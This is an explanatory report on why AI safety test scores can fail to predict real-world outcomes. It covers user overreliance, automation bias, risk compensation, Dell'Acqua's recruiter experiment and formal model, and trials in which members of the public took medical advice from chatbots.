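# When human use reverses the conclusions of AI model safety tests

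## What model-level safety tests measure and how human use can overturn them

AI developers usually test a model for safety before they release it, and most of these tests involve no users. The developer sends the model a fixed set of questions or requests, grades the replies, and reports what share were wrong or harmful. People then use the model to pick job candidates, decide whether a symptom needs a doctor, or write software, and the harm or benefit depends on what they do with the replies. Someone may follow a wrong answer without checking it, misread a correct one, or go to a worse source after the model refuses to help. A model can therefore score better than its predecessor on these tests and still leave its users worse off.

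A *model-level test* scores a model's outputs to fixed inputs, with no real user involved. A *user study* is an experiment that measures what people decide or produce with the model. The two can disagree even when both are done well, because they measure different things.

### A model-level test, step by step

In 2026, Anthropic ran a typical model-level test on its model Claude Fable 5.1. It gave the model prompts that ask for something clearly harmful, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and checked whether each reply helped with the requested harm. Fable 5.1 replied harmlessly to 94.67% of the prompts over the API, the direct connection that software developers use, and to 99.53% on claude.ai, the consumer website, which adds a standing set of instructions to every conversation. A companion test uses harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and counts needless refusals. Fable 5.1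 refused none of these prompts over the API and 0.34% on the website.

The graders look only at the text of the reply, not at what happens afterwards. In one scenario, a user asked for a drug dose to inject, and the model declined to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively, so many such replies counted as failures because of their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Whether such a reply harms or protects the user depends on whether they were going to inject anyway and what they would have read instead, which a grader cannot tell from the text.

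Longer tests do not involve real people either. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays the user, following a written description of a persona and its tactics. Over the API, Fable 5.1 replied harmlessly to 99.3% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the longer conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. On the website, the figure for longer conversations was 94%. The single-prompt and conversation results are not directly comparable because they use different grading rules, and one bad turn is enough to fail a whole conversation. Still, the format of a test clearly matters a great deal, even when no real person is involved.

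An *output-level benchmark* is a standardised model-level test that lets outsiders compare many systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons that covers 12 categories of hazard. A group of specialised language models labels each reply as violating or not violating the standard, people check a small percentage of the labels, and the system under test receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. According to the paper, contractors wrote the prompts because collecting real ones would have raised privacy problems. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, which leaves out hazards that build up over a long dialogue or through repeated use. The benchmark also excludes inaccurate medical advice, although "specialised advice" on health is one of the 12 categories, and a buyer who saw only the grade could easily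 miss this exclusion.

Model-level safety tests are still useful. They are fast and repeatable, and some failures can be identified without a user study. If a model leaks private data, for example, the harm occurs no matter who reads the reply. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) describes the format as an input, an output and a judgement of the output against a reference or rubric. It defends this format when the response is the natural thing to assess, and warns against turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation. Problems arise when the harm depends on what someone decides to do with the response.

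### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out a widely used scheme that sorts evaluations into three layers by what they examine. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers whether the system works for the people using it, which of them it works for, and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers the wider structures around the system, such as the economy, public institutions and the natural environment.

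The paper uses misinformation to illustrate the layers. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether those statements deceive anyone requires studying people, because the answer depends on who is using the model, what they are using it for, and whether the application clearly marks synthetic content. Damage to public knowledge also depends on factors such as whether there are trusted institutions that check facts. A low rate of false statements is a good result on the capability test, but it doesn't establish that people won't be deceived or that public knowledge won't be damaged.

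The scheme draws on an older argument in safety engineering. Engineers who handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes could examine each component for possible failures and add up the results. That method fails when people and software interact more freely, because accidents can then arise from combinations of parts that each work as designed. Weidinger and colleagues therefore call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". In their scheme, evaluators can work on all the layers at once. The layers also overlap. A tester who tries to trick a model into harmful output is testing the model, but is also finding out how hard it would be for a malicious user to do the same.

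Most safety evaluations test model capability. In a review of these evaluations, Google DeepMind (2023) placed 85.6% in the capability layer, 9.1% in human interaction and 5.3% in systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, found much the same pattern in more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and the end of 2023. They attribute it partly to convenience, since AI practitioners know automated benchmarks and outsiders can query a commercial model even when they cannot see its training data. Those counts are old, but *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) still describes the static, single-turn format as dominant.

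Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that most evaluations with human participants use them as judges rather than as users. Their example is a Google test in which experts assessed a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts could say whether the answers were accurate, but the test did not measure how much further a person would get with those answers than with a search engine.

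### How people change the outcome

Four mechanisms recur in explanations of why good test results do not carry over to human use. They overlap, and a single study can involve several.

*Overtrust* means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. The paper calls this behaviour "overreliance" and uses "trust" for the attitude behind it. The distinction matters when a study reports only how much participants said they trusted a model, because people also rely on tools to save time or reduce their workload, without thinking especially well of them.

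*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the standard division into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out. A writer makes an error of commission by accepting a spelling checker's wrong correction, and an error of omission by missing a misspelt surname that the checker did not underline. The bias is much older than chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and military settings and explained the bias by how people allocate attention. People skip verification most when their minds are already busy, which is a safety problem because busy people are also the most likely to want help.

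*Risk compensation* means taking less care because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Similarly, a firm might drop its second human reviewer after buying an AI model with an excellent safety grade. This can happen without anyone at the firm believing a particular answer, because the firm drops the reviewer before the model produces one.

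*Displacement* means moving to another source or tool after the first one refuses or becomes restricted. Suppose a chatbot declines to say whether two medicines are safe together. A model-level test may count the refusal as safe, even though the person who asked then gets a wrong answer from an anonymous forum.

People can also rely on a system too little. They may ignore correct advice because they have seen the system make mistakes or have grown tired of false alarms. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this as the opposite failure to overreliance. A disappointing result in a user study of a good model therefore does not by itself show that people trusted the model too much.

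### Three kinds of result

"Human use overturned the test" can mean three different findings. In a *ranking reversal*, model B beats model A when researchers test each alone, but people do worse with B than with A. In a *benefit reversal*, the model does well alone, but people do worse with it than without it. In a *failure to transfer*, the model does well alone, but people do no better with it than without it. The following figures are invented and show the share of cases with a correct outcome.

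| Result | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking reversal | A 80%, B 90% | 65% | 75% with A, 70% with B |
| Benefit reversal | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Failure to transfer | 90% | 70% | 70% |

The following sections label each result with one of these names, because many studies cited as reversals show only a failure to transfer. The distinction matters in practice because a failure to transfer may mean that a hospital has wasted its money, while a benefit reversal is a reason to switch the system off.

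The table also shows which comparisons a study needs. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone with their ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Without the people-alone condition, researchers can't distinguish between a benefit reversal, a failure to transfer, and a modest improvement. To detect a ranking reversal, they need to test two models, each both alone and with people using it.

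The same paper measures the size of the effect by dividing performance with the AI by performance without it. This ratio was designed to measure how much a model helps people do harm, but it can be used for any task. In the table, it is 0.86 for the benefit reversal and exactly 1 for the failure to transfer. For the ranking reversal, it is 1.15 with model A and 1.08 with model B. Both are above 1, so people in that example gain from either model, and B would still be worth using if A were unavailable. A ranking reversal is evidence about which model to choose, but it may not show whether to use one at all.

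Researchers can also easily conclude too soon that a result fails to transfer. A small study may find no statistically significant difference because it had too few participants to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for equivalence tests instead, in which researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, then show that the true effect is probably that small.

### The arithmetic of error uptake

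A simple product shows how a safer-looking model can do more damage:

harm per use = model error rate × error uptake × severity

The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, which a model-level test can estimate. *Error uptake* is the share of those errors that users act on without catching them. Severity is the average harm from an error that somebody acts on. Multiplying the three gives the average harm per answer over many uses.

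In a hypothetical example, model A errs in 10% of its answers, and users act on 30% of those errors. Model B errs in 5% of its answers, but users act on 80% of the errors. In 1,000 uses, model A makes 100 errors and users act on 30 of them, while model B makes 50 errors and users act on 40. A model-level test ranks B first because it makes half as many errors. Yet if the errors are equally severe, the rate of harmful use is 3% with A and 4% with B.

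When errors are equally severe, the safety ranking reverses if uptake rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Here the error rate fell by a factor of 2, while uptake rose by a factor of 2.67, from 30% to 80%. If users had acted on fewer than 60% of B's errors, B would have been the safer model in use as well as on the test.

Uptake cannot exceed 100%, which limits this argument. Model A's rate of harmful use is 3%, so a model that errs in fewer than 3% of its answers must have a lower rate, even if its users act on every error. Where people already act on 80% of a model's errors, uptake can grow by a factor of 1.25 at most, so any successor that cuts the error rate by more than a fifth will also have a lower rate of harmful use. Ranking reversals are therefore most plausible where people currently check a lot and the new model is only moderately better. Severity can also change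 the ranking. If B's remaining errors did half as much damage as A's, B would do less harm per use despite the higher uptake.

Uptake may rise as models improve, because people have less reason to check for errors when errors are rare. A formal model of effort and AI quality makes this idea precise in the hiring case. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident tone as facts, which makes the errors hard to spot. But uptake also depends on the product and the task. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. The same model could have an uptake of 30% in one product and 80% in another, and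 only a study of people using each product would show the difference.

The product counts wrong answers that people act on but ignores correct answers that they reject. It counts no harm from refusals, so displacement has to be calculated separately. It also leaves out the mistakes people would have made on their own, and including them can favour an imperfect model. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that a fallible AI can still make a fallible person safer if the two tend to miss different things.

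Total harm also depends on how often people use the model. Suppose that people consult model A 1,000 times a week but consult model B 3,000 times because they think it is better. The number of errors they act on each week rises from 30 to 120. Even if uptake had stayed at 30%, the number would have risen to 45, although each use would have been safer. The extra 2,000 uses also produce correct answers, and some replace a worse source or a guess, so a higher total does not prove that people are worse off. To find out whether they are, a researcher would have to know what people would have done instead of consulting the model those extra times.

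## Recruiters who judged less accurately with the better AI

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested directly for a ranking reversal by giving professional recruiters either a better or a worse AI. His data give some support to the claim that a better AI can make its users perform worse, but much less than most retellings suggest. Writers on AI at work often cite his working paper as proof of that claim.

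### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform, at their usual hourly rates, and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. He told them to choose whom to interview based on maths ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so he knew whether each candidate was above the required level. The recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each CV, and the software recorded their clicks and their time. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

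He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI, and one received perfect predictions taken from the test scores. The other two received recommendations from algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment. The best of those algorithms was right about 85% of the time on these applications, and a blend of two middling ones was right about 75% of the time. In the instructions, he told each group how accurate its AI was.

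Each recruiter judged four applications unaided and then eight with the assigned AI, learning after each one whether the decision was right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions. He reports that including those recruiters gives consistent results.

He preregistered two measures of accuracy. The first is whether the decision to interview or reject was right. The second also counts the recruiter's confidence, scoring each decision from 1 (certain and wrong) to 10 (certain and right).

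### What the recruiters did

The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| Group | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% accurate AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% accurate AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
| Perfect predictions | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

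Recruiters with the 75% AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with the 75% group being anywhere from about four points ahead to about two points behind. On the 1–10 scale, the 75% group led by 0.21 points (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and initial accuracy). The evidence for a ranking reversal therefore comes from the 1–10 scale. Right answers score higher on that scale when recruiters are more certain of them, so some of the gap may come from recruiters' confidence rather than their choices.

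There was no benefit reversal. On average, recruiters with AI decided correctly 5.9 points more often than those without, but this average includes the group with perfect predictions. The 75% AI produced a significant gain over no AI, while the 85% AI did not. The 85% AI's result could be a failure to transfer, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, while those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI slowed recruiters down and the better AI didn't noticeably speed them up, so the phrase "falling asleep" describes this poorly. The slower recruiters didn't look at significantly more of each CV, though, as the number of clicks hardly differed between the groups.

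The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters followed the AI when it was wrong. Recruiters who agree with a recommendation are right only if the AI is right, so this rate can be estimated from the accuracy figures and how often recruiters followed the AI. By this estimate, they followed about half of the 85% accurate AI's wrong recommendations but only about 5% of the 75% accurate AI's. The second figure is hard to believe, because recruiters who got 28% of decisions wrong unaided would have had to catch nearly every mistake by the weaker AI while also overruling about three in ten of its correct recommendations. Perhaps the weaker AI's accuracy on these particular candidates differed from the stated 75%.

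Dell'Acqua attributes the advantage of the 75% AI mainly to experienced recruiters. Among recruiters who said they had considerable experience in recruiting, the 75% AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the others, it was 0.4 and 2.5. Experienced recruiters also gained less from perfect predictions (10.9 points against 16.8). This fits his view that they are more willing to go against the AI, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when its predictions are perfect. But only 49 recruiters were in the less experienced group, about a dozen for each kind of AI, so these differences are very uncertain.

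He also writes in his abstract that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. The scored applications don't show this, since the gain from the 75% AI was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second.

### Disputes over what the result means

Popular accounts have exaggerated a borderline difference. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that also appeared on Big Think, says that recruiters "blindly followed" the better AI, but they departed from its advice on about a quarter of applications. The book also says they made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, which would be a benefit reversal, but on average they did slightly better. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, published by Harvard Business School's AI Institute in 2026, called the results "clear and striking" and did not mention the p-values.

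Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the same table in nearly the opposite way. If the recruiters with the 85% AI had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time, but their changes lowered accuracy to about 74%. He argues that they interfered too much, and that a firm that wanted accurate predictions should have taken them out of the process. The recruiters with the 75% AI, despite their extra time, ended up almost exactly as accurate as their AI alone.

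Dell'Acqua compares two groups of recruiters because he assumes that firms will keep a person involved, often for good reasons, such as knowledge the software lacks. Collins compares the recruiters with the software. Both readings can be right, since the recruiters with the 85% AI may have accepted too many of its errors and certainly rejected many of its correct recommendations.

Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. The better AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have changed how people behaved, and he suspects that the percentages had no effect. The practice round would not have made the difference in accuracy much clearer, because over eight applications the better AI makes 1.2 errors on average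 and the weaker one makes 2. He suggests giving the better AI the more cautious description, which might keep users alert without making the software worse. He expects the effect on time to replicate but doubts that the effect on accuracy will. There seems to be no published replication so far.

### The formal model

Dell'Acqua also gives a mathematical argument for why a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. In the model, a candidate is either good or weak. The AI sends a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and high values suggest a good candidate. The signal's precision is a number *a*. For a good candidate, the chance that the signal is below any value *x* is *x* to the power *a*. For a weak candidate, the chance that it is above 1 − *x* is also *x* to the power *a*. At *a* = 1 the signal carries no information about the candidate, and as *a* grows it comes closer to showing with certainty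 whether the candidate is good or weak.

The recruiter sees the signal and works out the probability that the candidate is good. If half of all candidates are good, this posterior probability is

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can then follow the machine or make an effort. Effort always reveals the right answer, but it subtracts *C* from the value of a correct decision, which is 1. Someone who follows the machine when P is 0.95 has a 5% chance of being wrong, so effort isn't worthwhile if *C* is 0.1. In general, the recruiter makes an effort only when P lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

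Greater precision then has two effects. The machine makes fewer mistakes, but it also sends more signals that look conclusive, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates. The following worked example takes *C* = 0.1, and its figures are not from the paper. The machine alone, recommending everyone with a signal above one half, errs with probability 0.5^a. The recruiter stops checking when the signal is below a threshold *t* or above 1 − *t*, where

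(t/(1−t))^(a−1) = C/(1−C)

The pair errs only when a good candidate's signal falls below *t* or a weak candidate's rises above 1 − *t*. Each case has probability t^a.

| Precision a | Machine alone errs | Recruiter checks | Pair errs | Errors plus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.56% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 20% | 1.11% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.66% | 1.6% |

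Raising *a* from 2 to 3 halves the machine's errors but increases the pair's errors by about half, which is a ranking reversal. This happens because error uptake triples, from 4% to 12.5%. Uptake then rises to 18% and 21%, too slowly to cancel out the machine's improvement. By *a* = 5 the pair makes fewer errors than at *a* = 2, so the reversal covers only part of the range, even in a model built to produce one.

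The recruiter in this model knows exactly how precise the machine is and skips a check only when it would take more effort than it is worth. So telling users the true error rate would not remove the reversal.

### Two assumptions behind the reversal

The first assumption is that effort always yields the right answer. It implies that a recruiter without AI would check everyone and never make a mistake, so any imperfect AI would lower accuracy. In the experiment, recruiters without AI were wrong 28% of the time, and those with either imperfect AI were more accurate on average. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is a simplification but argues that the basic tension would remain without it.

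How much of the effect remains depends on how good people are at the task. Suppose that a recruiter who makes an effort relies on their own reading of the CV and is right 72% of the time, as the recruiters without AI were. With *C* still at 0.1, effort is worthwhile only if the machine's answer has more than a 38% chance of being wrong. The recruiter and machine together are then right about 79% of the time if the machine is 75% accurate, and about 87% of the time if it is 85% accurate. Improving the machine makes the pair less accurate only when the machine is right less than about 60% of the time, and then by about one point. With these more realistic figures, the model no longer predicts that recruiters do better with a 75% AI than with an 85% AI. If they really do, the difference needs another explanation, such as the wording of the instructions or a jump in attention that the model doesn't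 describe.

The assumption of perfect effort also leads to a second theorem, that people who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions, because they check more often and, in the model, checking always gives the right answer. In the experiment, however, recruiters overruled about 15% of the perfect predictions and were wrong each time.

The second assumption is about what counts as a worse outcome. The table's last column adds the recruiter's effort to the errors, and this total falls at every step, even the one where accuracy gets worse. Whether the recruiter is worse off with the more precise machine depends on whether the saved effort has any value.

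Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI. Over the 32 applications, that saved six minutes, worth about $4 at the average hourly rate. The 75% group made about a third of one extra correct decision per recruiter, if the difference was real, so each extra correct decision took about $12 of recruiter time. A firm filling a senior post might pay that to avoid a mistake, while one sifting thousands of applicants might not. Few people would accept more mistakes to save this much time on a safety decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

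In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who have limited capacity and can put the time they save into additional projects. If these workers judge the AI's abilities correctly, a better AI always raises their total performance. It can lower performance only if they overestimate the AI and withdraw too much effort. Underestimating it slows the gains but does not reverse them. Dell'Acqua's recruiter, by contrast, makes more errors with a better AI even when judging its abilities perfectly. The results differ because Qi and Wang count everything a worker completes, while Dell'Acqua measures accuracy per decision.

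A third possibility is that accuracy stays the same when the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who chooses how many minutes to spend checking an AI's draft. Checking isn't worth the time below a certain error rate. If the AI's error rate is above that threshold, a well-calibrated worker lets through defects at the threshold rate, so a better AI saves time but doesn't reduce defects in the finished work. With a threshold of 1%, for example, 1% of tasks end with a defect whether the AI errs in 20% of drafts or in 5%. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is lets through 10% in the first case and all 5% in the second. Neither worker lets through more defects as the AI improves, so this model produces no ranking reversal.

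Employers could in principle pay people to keep checking, but the price rises as errors become rarer. Suppose a worker needs an expected reward of 10 cents to make a check worth the effort, and a check always finds an error if there is one. If the AI makes an error in one of every ten answers, a bonus of $1 for each error avoided is just enough. If it makes one in a thousand, the bonus has to be $100. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, notes that a firm might rationally choose a less reliable AI for this reason. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that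 people know where to look for errors.

### The older dispute over road safety

Economists and psychologists had a similar argument about cars decades earlier. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1975) examined the seat belts and other devices that US law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them, but Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset virtually the whole benefit by driving more dangerously. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians did. As in Dell'Acqua's model, the people who took less care got something in exchange, here faster or easier journeys.

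Critics accepted that drivers might respond a little but disputed the size of the response. Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman's data mixed regulated cars with vehicles the rules did not cover, such as motorcycles. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied US seat belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall. They found no significant evidence that it increased danger to people outside the car.

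The best-known experiment took place at a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. Some of its taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. These taxis had about as many accidents as the rest. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. The psychologist Gerald Wilde used the study to support his theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk at a level they accept. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams (1998) rejected the theory, pointing to the many safety measures that had reduced injuries.

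Accidents stayed about as frequent with the better brakes in the taxi study, which this report counts as a failure to transfer rather than a reversal. The road evidence as a whole suggests that partial compensation is plausible and full compensation is unusual. Compensation is also more plausible when people notice the safeguard. A driver can feel anti-lock brakes working but never notices a steering column designed to collapse in a crash. The recruiters' instructions stated the AI's accuracy, so compensation is more plausible in their case.

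### Newer experiments on AI errors and reliance

More recent experiments confirm that people make less effort when an AI seems reliable, but they don't show accuracy falling as a result. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, showing them an AI's estimate of the probability for each one. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. Yet seeing the estimates raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the information more than made up for the reduced effort. Like the recruiters, they would have done better to follow the AI whenever it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. However, the experiment used one AI whose certainty varied from case to case, so it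 did not compare a better AI with a worse one.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 points overall. People gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they behaved almost identically with both models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users relax as the AI gets better, at least when they haven't been told how good it is.

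The same paper describes how a better AI can cause harm even when recruiters try just as hard. Suppose a recruiter notices a candidate's physics degree, and the AI recommends the candidate largely because of that degree. If the recruiter treats the recommendation as independent support, they count the degree twice. A stronger AI adds to this double counting, which can make the recruiter less accurate. If the recruiter gives the AI full weight, this can happen only when they already have more than half of the AI's evidence. At the low level of trust that Kong and colleagues measured, the overlap would have to exceed about 86%, and in their data it was fairly small.

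Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the error rate of a generative AI directly. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new task, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Based on the success rates participants had just seen, the chance was worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents, although success also depended on how well they wrote their own instructions to the tool. Bids fell as the error rate rose, but by much less than the success rate did. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce reliance significantly more than failures on hard ones. The bids measure willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people check its work, so the experiment does not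 show whether a lower error rate leads users of generative AI to miss a larger share of its mistakes.

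## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study received the AI's recommendation automatically, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to describe the headache first, and may leave out the detail that would have pointed to the right illness. A chatbot that scores well on tests can therefore fail to help people even if nobody trusts it too much.

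*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the best-known trial of medical advice from chatbots, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Their partners included MLCommons, the nonprofit behind the AILuminate benchmark. The team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or calling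 an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models without participants. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

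This is chiefly a failure to transfer. The trial had nearly 1,300 participants, so it is unlikely to have missed a benefit close to what a score of 94.9% would lead people to expect. A benefit reversal on one of the two measures is still possible, because "no better" can also describe a somewhat worse result and the press release gives no figures for the control group.

Accuracy fell much more between the test and the trial for naming the condition (about 60 percentage points) than for choosing what to do (about 12). The second measure matters more for safety, since a patient who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know what is wrong. Even on their own, the models chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases, so a participant who typed in the whole scenario and followed the advice exactly would still often have made the wrong choice. The contrast between the test and the trial therefore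 depends partly on which test score one starts from. A buyer who looked only at the diagnosis score would have expected an excellent adviser, but the score for choosing care was a reason to worry even before the trial.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), he says chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. The Oxford result doesn't contradict him, because the control group could use ordinary sources of information. But it suggests that people who already had a search engine gained little from switching to these three models.

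All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it has since corrected some of the problems. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness. A real patient can answer follow-up questions the scenario's author didn't anticipate, such as whether lying down makes the pain worse. But a real patient may also be frightened or in pain, and doesn't start with a tidy written account of the symptoms. It is hard to say which difference would matter more.

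### Where the conversations broke down

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes three problems. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed. Small changes in how they worded a question produced very different answers. The answers often mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart.

Bean gave Riddle an example of the first two. Two participants described the same life-threatening scenario to a chatbot, and one of them wrote that it was "the worst headache I've ever had". The chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room and the other to take aspirin and stay at home. A doctor would probably have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it came on, because doctors learn to ask about symptoms patients don't think to mention.

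These problems compound, so several moderate ones can produce a poor result. Suppose, using invented figures, that users tell the model enough for it to suggest the right condition in 60% of conversations, and that they pick that suggestion out from the others in 60% of those. Users would then identify the right condition in 36% of conversations, even though the model could score 95% when given complete descriptions. Multiplying error rate by uptake does not capture this loss, because many people never received the right answer or failed to recognise it.

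The evidence for the three problems is thinner than the evidence for the overall result. The researchers read 30 of the conversations by hand and found incomplete descriptions from participants and misleading replies from the models, but they could not tell how much of the loss each problem caused. This matters to developers because a chatbot that asks more questions should help if most of the loss comes from missing information, but if it comes from mixed answers, more questions won't help unless the final advice is also clearer.

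The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, and the results did not predict how real people would do. In Anthropic's longer safety tests, a model plays the user, so those tests may also miss this kind of failure.

### Willingness to follow inaccurate advice

A user's last protection against a chatbot's wrong answer is to doubt it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether people doubt wrong medical answers in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The details below come from the version they posted in 2024, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

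The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. The researchers then picked 30 AI answers with high ratings, 30 with low ratings, and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. They recruited 300 people, 100 for each of three experiments, and showed each person ten questions, each with one answer.

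In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. In the second, 96 people imagined that they had asked the question themselves and rated the answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
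| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. They rated the high-accuracy answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. The differences in willingness to follow the advice or to seek care were not statistically significant.

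The result is less alarming than it sounds. An answer counted as low-accuracy if at least three of the four doctors replied "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison, because they were short forum replies, some of them badly typed. Six other doctors who rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the HealthTap doctors, so members of the public who rated the two about equally were not obviously being unreasonable.

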